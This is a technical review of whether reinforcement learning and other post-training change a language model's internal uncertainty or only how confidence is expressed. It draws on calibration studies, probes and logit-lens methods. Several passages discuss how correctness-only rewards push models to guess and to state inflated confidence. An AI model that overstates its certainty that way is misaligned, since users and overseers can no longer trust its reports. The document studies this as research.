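# Does reinforcement learning change a language model's internal uncertainty, or only how it is expressed?

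## What it means for uncertainty to change inside a model or only in its output

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it can include training on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on rewards for answers that an automatic checker marks as correct. Most public chat assistants have gone through several of these kinds of post-training.

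A base model's output probabilities often match how frequently its answers are right, but after post-training they are often too high. Post-training may change the network's internal estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, or it may change only how the network converts that estimate into output probabilities. If only the conversion has changed, the network still contains an accurate estimate, which an engineer could try to recover from its internal activity to catch false answers.

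### From prompt to probability

The network starts by replacing each token of the prompt with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Researchers call the vector at a given layer and token position a hidden state. Each layer computes two updates to it: an attention update, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward update, which depends only on the vector at that position. The layer adds both to the hidden state and does not replace it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer ℓ as

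h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

Because layers add, a quantity that an early layer writes into the hidden state can still be there at the end, beside whatever later layers have put in. After the last layer, L, three operations produce the probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L)).

The normalisation, norm, rescales the final hidden state to a standard size. The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one row per token in the vocabulary, and multiplying by it gives each token a score, its logit. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this step turns 768 numbers into 50,257 (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*). Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

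Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0, the first gets probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and the second gets 0.12. The gap of 2 is the first token's log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is its probability. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 4 mean 0.98.

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so the probability the model gives that letter can serve as its confidence. With open questions, the same answer can be worded in several ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of one wording can understate the model's confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples 50 responses to each question, groups them by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the model's confidence.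 Other researchers prompt the model to write its confidence as a number.

### Calibration, discrimination and probes

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% should be right. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence.

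Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, describe AUROC as "indifferent to calibration", and a model can do perfectly on one and badly on the other. A model that is right half the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 has perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. If it instead gives its right answers 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.98, its AUROC is 1 but its calibration is very poor.

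A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a label from hidden states, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model's answer will be correct. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, using learned weights, and converts it into a probability. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, stress that a probe is an external decoder. Its success shows that the hidden state carries information about the label, but not whether the network uses that information to produce its answer.

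### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. For example, a network might be unable to distinguish between questions that each have two possible answers, A and B, where A is right 70% of the time. If the network gives A the probability q, its expected loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7.

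*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to whole responses. It considers multiplying the probability of every response above some probability threshold by a factor s, then renormalising. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has the same size as the gap between the total probability the model gives those responses and their true frequency. If there is a gap, this simple rescaling would lower the loss, so an easy improvement is still available to training. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a related equivalence for confidence in an answer's meaning, but add the condition that the network must be able to predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing, which it often cannot do in long step-by-step reasoning.

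Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on example answers with the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the argument for calibration still applies, at least on questions like those in the training data.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from the SFT model. Developers sample pairs of answers from it, and people mark the answer they prefer in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the SFT model.

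Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise

−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, π the model in training, π_ref the starting model, β a constant and σ the function that converts log-odds to probabilities. This too is a cross-entropy loss, but the event it scores is "people prefer this answer". It does not score "this answer is right".

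Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with a checker that compares the model's final answer with the known solution or runs its code. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

On the 70% questions, a network that answers A with probability q now has an expected reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so the best policy under the reward is to answer A every time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training on expected reward can in practice put much of a model's probability on single outputs. Declining to answer gets zero reward, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a guess is therefore always at least as good as "I don't know" under such grading. A confidence figure that the model writes beside its answer does not affect the reward. A preference-based reward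 might favour well-judged hedging, but nothing in the objective requires it.

The fault lies in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract from the correctness reward the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.25 if the model states 0.9 and reaches its minimum, 0.21, if it states 0.7. They prove that the combined reward favours giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that likelihood accurately. Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but it does not rule calibration out.

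These stages often come in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, describes a pipeline of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model therefore mixes the effects of all three. Published intermediate checkpoints allow finer comparisons. The Olmo 3 family also includes "RL-Zero" models, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026).

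Theory does say what distribution reinforcement learning should end in when it includes the drift penalty. As Rafailov and colleagues set out, the optimum is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The starting model is normally the SFT model, though it can be the base model. With two possible answers, the formula simply adds the difference in their rewards, divided by β, to the starting log-odds. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same result to RLHF and RLVR alike, while noting that practical algorithms only approximate the objective. Some runs drop the penalty altogether, among them the Olmo 3 reinforcement learning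 stage and the experiments of Damani and colleagues.

Even where the formula holds exactly, it determines only the output distribution. Training could produce that distribution by changing the network's first layers, its last layers or its unembedding matrix.

### Three accounts of what post-training changes

Suppose a base model has an internal signal that tracks how likely an answer is to be right. This is a reasonable assumption, because researchers have found that linear probes can separate true from false statements in hidden states. What could post-training do to this signal?

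Reinforcement learning could leave a model's internal uncertainty signal intact and change only how the signal maps to output probabilities. A probe could then recover a good estimate from an overconfident model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a probe is better calibrated than the stated confidence of reasoning models. Post-training may not have caused this gap, since the base models may have had one too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares post-trained models with their base models and finds that the internal direction separating true from false statements is much the same in both. The post-trained models had gone through either SFT alone or the full sequence of stages, so the result does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

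On a second account, post-training changes the signal itself. The signal might shift upward, so that the internal estimate becomes as overconfident as the output, or it might fade until right and wrong answers look alike in the hidden states. Fading is worse, because a researcher can correct for a uniform shift but can't recover a distinction that the hidden states no longer contain.

Training a model to express uncertainty can change mainly its output or also its internal representations. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares two models trained for this purpose, one to state its confidence and the other to emit a marker during its reasoning when it becomes uncertain. Training changed the weights of both models by similar amounts and in similar places. However, the geometry of the hidden states stayed close to the base model's in the model that states its confidence,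 while it diverged progressively through the late layers in the model that emits a marker.

The remaining possibility is that the old signal survives while new computation adds to it or bypasses it. Du and colleagues tested something like this for factual knowledge. While one model judged whether a statement was true, they overwrote one of its hidden states with the corresponding state from another model. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that the base model's representations still function after post-training and that new ones have also developed. They also cite an earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that DPO left the vectors that promote toxic text in place, and the model learned offsets that avoid them.

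This account overlaps with a changed readout, since new computation that adds the same amount of confidence to every answer amounts to one. But if it adds more confidence to some answers than to others, for reasons unrelated to whether they are right, the output gets worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones even though the old signal is unchanged.

### Three senses of "readout"

Researchers define "readout" differently. Lombardo and colleagues mean the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. This is the easiest part to inspect, but confidence can change substantially while the matrix stays fixed. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. These neurons write along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they have little direct effect on any logit. But they make the hidden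 state longer, and the normalisation then shrinks the whole vector. This narrows the gaps between logits and flattens the probabilities, usually without changing the top token.

Other work locates the change in the late layers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), for example, finds that extreme confidence emerges there. A late change is compatible with all three accounts, because late layers may be converting a finished estimate into logits or still computing the estimate.

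The third sense is the rule a network has learned for getting from uncertainty to an answer and its probability, wherever in the network that rule sits. The other two senses already have plain names, and the third is the one that matters for whether post-training changes a model's uncertainty or only how the model expresses it.

An example from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows how easily these senses are confused. The correct label is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the final hidden state holds that label exactly. The logit for class 0 is always 0, and the logit for class 1 is the label minus 2. The second logit is therefore −2 or −1, always below 0, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state gives the correct label on every one of those errors. The unembedding also preserves the label information, since the probability of class 1 is 0.12 when the label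 is 0 and 0.27 when the label is 1. The errors arise only because the model answers with whichever class has the larger logit.

They also ran the comparison on a real base model, Pythia-1.4B, which had to recall which item the prompt had paired with which name. On 193 errors from the end of pretraining, a decoder of the final hidden state did not do detectably better than a decoder of the logits. The test was small, and the task concerns recall rather than confidence.

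### One output, two internal states

Let u be the internal log-odds that an answer is right, and let the output log-odds be au + b, where a scales the internal log-odds and b shifts them. The table gives the output probability for three values of u under four readouts, each with its own a and b.

| Internal signal u | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 2 | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
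| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

If u is calibrated, the outputs are calibrated only when a = 1 and b = 0. Raising b to 2 makes every answer look more likely to be right, and doubling a pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1. Neither changes the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. With a = 0 and b = 2, the output is 0.88 for every answer and its AUROC drops to 0.5, although u still separates the answers as well as before. An output that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the signal.

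If an answer has u = 0, which is even odds, a readout with a = 1 and b = 2 gives an output probability of 0.88, while u still corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The output would also be 0.88 if training had instead left the readout at a = 1 and b = 0 and moved u to 2, so someone who sees only the output can't tell the two cases apart.

In a network with a single output, the two cases are equivalent, because adding 2 before the readout gives the same sum as adding 2 within it. But a language model can use the same signal to choose an answer, decide whether to hedge, and judge an answer that someone else proposes. A change in u itself affects everything that depends on it, whereas a change in only one readout can leave the others accurate.

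Probes offer a more direct test, but the result depends on how they are fitted. The researcher fits a frozen probe on the base model and applies it unchanged to the post-trained model. In the example, this probe would give 0.5 if only the readout had changed and 0.88 if u had moved. A refitted probe, trained afresh on the post-trained model's hidden states, would give 0.5 in both cases, because half of such answers are still right and fitting to those labels subtracts the extra 2. Refitting therefore tests whether the information is still present, but it can miss a shift in the signal. A frozen probe can detect the shift, but it also loses accuracy when training only moves the same information to a different direction in the hidden states.

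Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the accuracy of a frozen probe and a refitted probe on their recall task as an Olmo 3 model with no SFT or DPO underwent reinforcement learning with a coding reward. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's fell from 0.864 to 0.792. They caution that the difference between the probes does not show how much of the lost accuracy came from information that moved and how much came from information that disappeared.

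## Output probabilities before and after post-training

Output probabilities show which stage of training raises confidence, and whether the change is regular enough for a simple correction to undo it. They cannot show on their own whether training changed the model's internal uncertainty or only how the model expresses it.

### Repairing overconfidence with one temperature

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The underlying base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, especially the largest. The RLHF model looked very badly calibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed the problem on three separate evaluations.

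Researchers call the divisor a temperature, T:

p = softmax(z/T),

where z is the list of logits. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. The usual way to choose T, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, is to take held-out questions with known answers and find the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on them. If the kind of question changes, T needs fitting again.

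Suppose a base model gives three answers logits of 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training multiplies every logit by 2.5, the probabilities become 0.92, 0.08 and 0.01. Dividing the new logits by 2.5 restores the old ones, so this change loses no information.

Suppose that training instead adds 3 to the third answer's logit. The logits are then 2, 1 and 3, the probabilities are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, and the third answer has gone from least likely to most likely. Changing the temperature can't undo this, because dividing all three logits by the same positive number never changes their order. Subtracting 3 from the third logit would undo it, but that requires knowing which answer received the bonus. This is easy if training always favours option C, but if it favours whichever answer sounds most agreeable, the correction has to be different for every question.

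Changing the temperature preserves the order of the answers to one question, but with more than two options it can change which of two questions has the more confident answer. Suppose the top answer to one question has a single serious alternative, with a logit 0.5 lower, and the top answer to another has three, each with a logit 1 lower. The top answers have probabilities of 0.62 and 0.48. Multiplying all the logits by 2.5 raises these to 0.78 and 0.80, so the second question now has the more confident answer. Changing the temperature alone can therefore change AUROC as well as calibration.

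The repair at T = 2.5 would work equally well whether the internal signal is intact and the readout multiplies it by 2.5, or the internal signal itself has grown 2.5 times. The experiment also compares base models with a finished RLHF model, so it does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of the procedure. Kadavath and colleagues call it a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix.

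Later work gives some support to the warning. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) applied temperature scaling to a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, on questions unlike those used to fit the temperature. This removed only part of the overconfidence, and the model's most confident answers were still right less often than their probabilities implied. A single temperature adjusts confidence by the same factor everywhere, but the size of the error varied.

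A more extreme case comes from *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), in which an RLVR model writes a numerical confidence beside its answers to medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 47.9, which turns a stated confidence of 0.9 into 0.51 and 0.99 into 0.52. The model only stated values between 0.5 and 1, and the correction compresses them to between 0.50 and about 0.62. The corrected values may be better calibrated, but they are of very little use for judging which answers to trust. The paper concludes that the ranking of confidences is what matters for deciding which questions a model should decline.

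### Which stage raises confidence

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had shown that a finished RLHF model could be overconfident. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured LLaMA-7B's calibration through SFT and then RLHF to find out which step was responsible. The tests were predicting ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a factual passage, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. SFT generally made calibration worse, and more passes over the examples made it worse still. RLHF did not significantly worsen it further, even after three passes.

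SFT can harm calibration even though it uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The argument that this loss favours calibration holds only for questions like those in the training data, and the SFT datasets were small and narrow. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-generated instructions and responses, harmed calibration more than training on the same number of conversations written by volunteers. On MMLU, the model trained on the volunteers' conversations was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass, and got worse only later. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the variety of the examples explains the difference, though they admit that this is mostly intuition.

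Their RLHF result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless in general. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, and they had already found that LoRA limits the damage from SFT. The reinforcement learning was therefore mild, and it started from a model that SFT had already made worse.

Nakkiran and colleagues start from their proof linking calibration to the loss. If the answers to which a base model gives 70% probability are right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every wording of those answers would reduce the loss. They assume pretraining has already made any such correction that the network can easily learn, which would leave base models calibrated. The assumption is plausible, but they have proved only weaker versions of it.

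They tested the prediction in more than 650 experiments, on models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. To separate the effects of the training stages, they compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This result fits the theory but comes from only one model family.

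Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, before any post-training. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but was only a weak plurality of the answers they gave, so they were underconfident. A study that compares a base model answering immediately with a post-trained model that reasons first therefore mixes the effects of post-training and reasoning.

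*The Alignment Paradox* covers the longest sequence of stages. It tests the public checkpoints of Tulu 3, a series built on Llama-3.1-8B, on 22,267 factual questions, and counts an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. It also measures the entropy of the answer's first token, −Σ p log p, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. The table's fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

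| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

The base model's entropy equals that of an even choice among about 38 tokens, and the final model's equals that of an even choice among about 7. SFT accounts for nearly half of the fall in entropy, DPO for about 40% and RLVR for about an eighth. Of the three stages, DPO adds the most confident errors. Each stage used different data as well as a different objective, so these shares may not hold for recipes other than Tulu 3's.

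Confident right answers also became more common at every stage, increasing nearly fourfold overall. Simple sharpening would produce the same pattern. If training widens all the gaps between logits, many answers that had probabilities of 0.7 or 0.8 rise above 0.95, and a larger share of them are wrong than of the answers that were already above 0.95.

The paper's tables disagree with one another, so these figures are reliable only for the direction of the change in confidence. The tables give three different counts of confident errors for the base version of Mistral-7B on what should be the same questions (97, 63 and 1,615), and a count of 186 for an earlier release of the model. In one table, Mistral's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after instruction tuning, but in another it rises on both of the datasets that make up the total.

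Part of the rise depends on how the question is formatted. When the researchers removed the chat formatting, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and from 637 to 108 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. The corresponding base models made 63 and 18. The researchers conclude that the changed weights explain most of the increase, but their counts for Llama-3-8B suggest that the formatting explains more, since removing it eliminates about 85% of the excess over the base model. The same weights can evidently produce different confidence in the same answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a model's spread of answers to one wording of a question may not reflect its uncertainty about what the question means.

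### What reinforcement learning adds by itself

Two studies come closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning because they start with a model that has already had post-training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average. On competition problems, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Calibration error, counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence was present before this training.

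They also offer a proof that a reward for correctness leads to extreme confidence. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the correct responses, so a model can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on one of them. But if a problem has several correct responses, any mixture of them earns the same reward, so their claim that every optimum puts all the probability on one response is too strong.

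The other study, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026), compared SFT and RLVR on three Qwen3 models, using the same starting point for both methods. On a test of commonsense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error was 16.8% at the start, 6.0% after SFT and 14.8% after RLVR. Its accuracy was 80.5%, 81.3% and 83.8% respectively. RLVR lowered the calibration error mainly by raising accuracy, while nearly all the confidence values stayed close to 1. So RLVR preserved the model's existing overconfidence, and SFT removed much of it.

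SFT harmed calibration in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues but improved it in those of Yaldiz and colleagues, probably because the training examples differed. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the model directly on the answer letter, using the same kind of question as in the test, and a cross-entropy loss should produce calibration under those conditions. Training on general conversations gives the model much less practice at predicting answer letters.

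Reasoning also complicates this comparison, because the SFT models answered immediately and the RLVR models reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues found that after a reasoning trace, the answer letter mostly just reports a decision already made in the trace. If the trace ends with "the answer is B", the model will then give B a probability near 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. That probability is therefore a poor measure of the model's confidence in its answer, and weak evidence of how reinforcement learning affected its uncertainty.

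### Losing calibration and losing discrimination

Worse discrimination is harder to fix than bad calibration, and an improvement in calibration can hide it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), SFT designed to improve confidence reduced calibration error on unfamiliar kinds of question from 46.9% to 25.5%, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. The model became less confident on average, and its confidence was a slightly worse guide to which answers were right.

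*The Alignment Paradox* reports the largest drop in how well an uncertainty score separates right from wrong answers. The score is semantic entropy, the spread of a model's sampled answers across groups with different meanings. Its AUROC was 0.78 in base models and 0.51, barely above chance, in instruction-tuned models. The paper compares base models with finished ones, so it doesn't show which training stage caused the drop.

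Sharpening could produce an AUROC close to 0.51 without removing the information. Suppose that after training, the favoured answer has a probability of 0.999 on one question and 0.97 on another. The log-odds are far apart, at about 6.9 and 3.5, but ten samples will all agree 99% of the time on the first question and 74% of the time on the second. Whenever all the samples agree, the semantic entropy is exactly zero, and if it is zero for most questions, it cannot rank them. In the same study, repeated sampling gave the identical wrong answer for 68% of the instruction-tuned models' confident errors. The logits may still separate these errors from the right answers, and sampling at a higher temperature might reveal the difference.

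### Confidence before and after reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, ran the best-controlled comparison of training methods. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first was trained with SFT on correct solutions written by a larger model, the second with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and the third with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies a target distribution for each token. Because the starting model had already been post-trained, the experiment isolates what each method adds to a chat model and does not measure the effect of post-training a base model.

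Their confidence score for a token position is the average of −log p over the k most likely next tokens. The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because −log p is then large for the others. They first computed the score at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and tested how well it predicted which problems the model would solve. A problem counted as solved if most of the model's sampled answers were right.

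| Model | AUROC on MATH500 | Average AUROC over four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.613 | 0.594 |
| SFT | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.255 | 0.320 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.734 | 0.644 |

The AUROC of 0.255 after reinforcement learning is far below chance, so the problems the model went on to solve usually had lower scores than those it failed. Reversing the ranking gives an AUROC of 0.745, higher than that of any other model in the table. The output therefore still contains information about difficulty, although Li and colleagues interpret the result as a weaker ability to assess it.

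Chance is unlikely to explain the inversion on MATH500, where this model failed about 84 of the 500 problems. It is a more plausible explanation on the other three benchmarks, which are much smaller, although the score was inverted on all of them. The cause is unclear. The score depends on the first token of the response, so it might reflect a tendency to open responses to certain kinds of problem in a fixed way, rather than an estimate of difficulty. Each model's AUROC is also based on which problems that model solved, so the figures are not exactly comparable across models. Anyone using the reversed score would first need some problems with known answers to discover that it was reversed.

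Of the four models, the one trained by reinforcement learning had the most misleading confidence before reasoning began, but the most useful confidence for choosing among finished answers. Li and colleagues averaged the score over each complete reasoning trace, kept the most confident 10% of traces for each problem and took a majority vote among those. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, this raised average accuracy from 57.4% with an ordinary vote to 62.8%. The starting model barely gained, going from 46.2% to 46.4%, while the SFT model fell from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model from 58.5% to 53.5%.

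The two results are compatible because the early score has to rank different problems by difficulty, while the later one has to rank different attempts at the same problem. The later score also draws on more information, since the hidden states at the end of a trace depend on everything the model has written. When Li and colleagues tracked the score through the traces, the scores of right and wrong attempts by the reinforcement learning model were almost indistinguishable at first, then separated quickly once the model had committed to an approach. In the distilled model, the order reversed partway through, and wrong attempts ended up with higher scores than right ones.

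Reinforcement learning's effect on confidence varies within a response. The resulting confidence is misleading at one point and unusually helpful at another, which would be hard to explain if reinforcement learning had only multiplied the logits by a constant. Researchers who probe reasoning models must also choose which position in the response to measure.

### Retraining a post-trained model to predict text

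If post-training changes only the last step from internal state to output, a little more training on ordinary text should bring back the base model's predictions. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with chat models made from them by RLHF, on nine collections of text that included web pages, scientific papers and conversations with assistants. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, which is lower for better predictions. The chat models consistently predicted the text worse than their base models did, even on the kind of conversation they had been trained for.

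Li and colleagues next trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection, and the chat models still did worse. This result doesn't support the idea that the old predictions remained intact behind a changed output layer, but it doesn't refute it either, because more training might have closed the gap. They conclude only that recovery is not trivial. Predicting arbitrary text is also a much broader skill than estimating whether an answer is right, and a model could lose some of the first while keeping the second. Since the chat models had been through the full sequence of post-training, the result can't be attributed specifically to reinforcement learning.

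Another of their measurements is evidence against a uniform change of temperature. When the models continued their own text, the chat models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, the chat models gave non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did. A lower temperature would have reduced the number of such tokens on both kinds of text. Some of the chat models' extra confidence on their own text is also justified, because they write more predictable text than the base models do.

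### Which changes fit a changed readout

A network computes its output from its final hidden state, so any information the output contains about correctness must also be in that state. The reversed score of the reinforcement learning model ranks problems with an AUROC of 0.745, so the hidden state must hold at least that much information about which problems the model will solve. The starting model may already have had this information, or training may have added it. An output score at chance does not show that the hidden state has lost the information.

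Regular changes in output probabilities best fit a changed readout of the same internal signal. The clearest case is an RLHF model whose calibration a single temperature corrects on three different tests. The rise in both right and wrong confident answers across the Tulu 3 stages is also consistent with a changed readout. Both results would look the same if the internal signal itself had grown more extreme. An inverted ranking fits a readout with a negative slope, but it could equally come from a new internal signal that runs in the opposite direction.

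A change in the order of a model's answers doesn't show whether its internal uncertainty changed. *The Alignment Paradox* reports such a change from preference training alone. The researchers repeatedly trained an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B with DPO on the same preference pairs and tested it by always taking the most likely token. Between the first pass and the eighth, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%, while confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409. Sharpening alone can't lower accuracy in this test because it doesn't change which token is most likely, so training must have moved some wrong answers ahead of right ones. It could have done this by raising the wrong answers' scores late in the network while leaving the internal signal intact, or by damaging the signal itself.

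## Where in the network the added confidence appears

If post-training changed only the final step from hidden state to probabilities, a base model and its post-trained version would behave alike through most of their layers and differ in confidence only at the end. One study finds that confidence jumps in the last few layers, but base models seem to show much the same jump on the rare occasions when they are confident. Comparisons of weights before and after training also give little evidence that reinforcement learning works through the unembedding matrix.

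### The logit lens

The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as though it were the final one. A researcher runs the prompt through the model, takes the hidden state h_ℓ after layer ℓ, and applies the model's own final normalisation, unembedding matrix and softmax to it:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

Doing this at every layer gives a series of predictions that ends with the model's actual output. The gap between the two largest logits, called the margin, measures confidence at each layer. If only two tokens have any probability, the margin equals the log-odds of the more likely one.

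The final hidden state is h_ℓ plus everything that the later layers add to it. The lens shows what the model would output if those layers added nothing. This situation never occurs in training, and the result can be misleading. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had last read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others until the end of the network. At most layers, its average prediction differed from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For comparison, the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

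They give two reasons for the failures. The updates from later layers may not average to zero, in which case the lens would omit a constant contribution that the network relies on. The network may also represent the same information along different directions at different layers, while the unembedding matrix reads only the directions used at the final layer.

The second problem can make confidence seem to arise later than it does. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, the margin equals the second, and normalisation has no effect. An early layer writes a 4 in the first coordinate, and the last layer copies it to the second. The logit lens gives a margin of 0 at every layer before the last and then a margin of 4, although the early layer had already computed the number.

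### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to correct both problems. For each layer it has a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

The vector b_ℓ approximates the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A_ℓ converts the directions used at layer ℓ into those used at the end. In the two-coordinate example, the matrix could copy the first coordinate to the second, and the margin would be 4 from the early layer onwards. The researcher freezes the model and fits A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. The fitting does not use the correct answers, so it does not train the lens to learn anything the model itself does not predict. In the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, the lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text much better.

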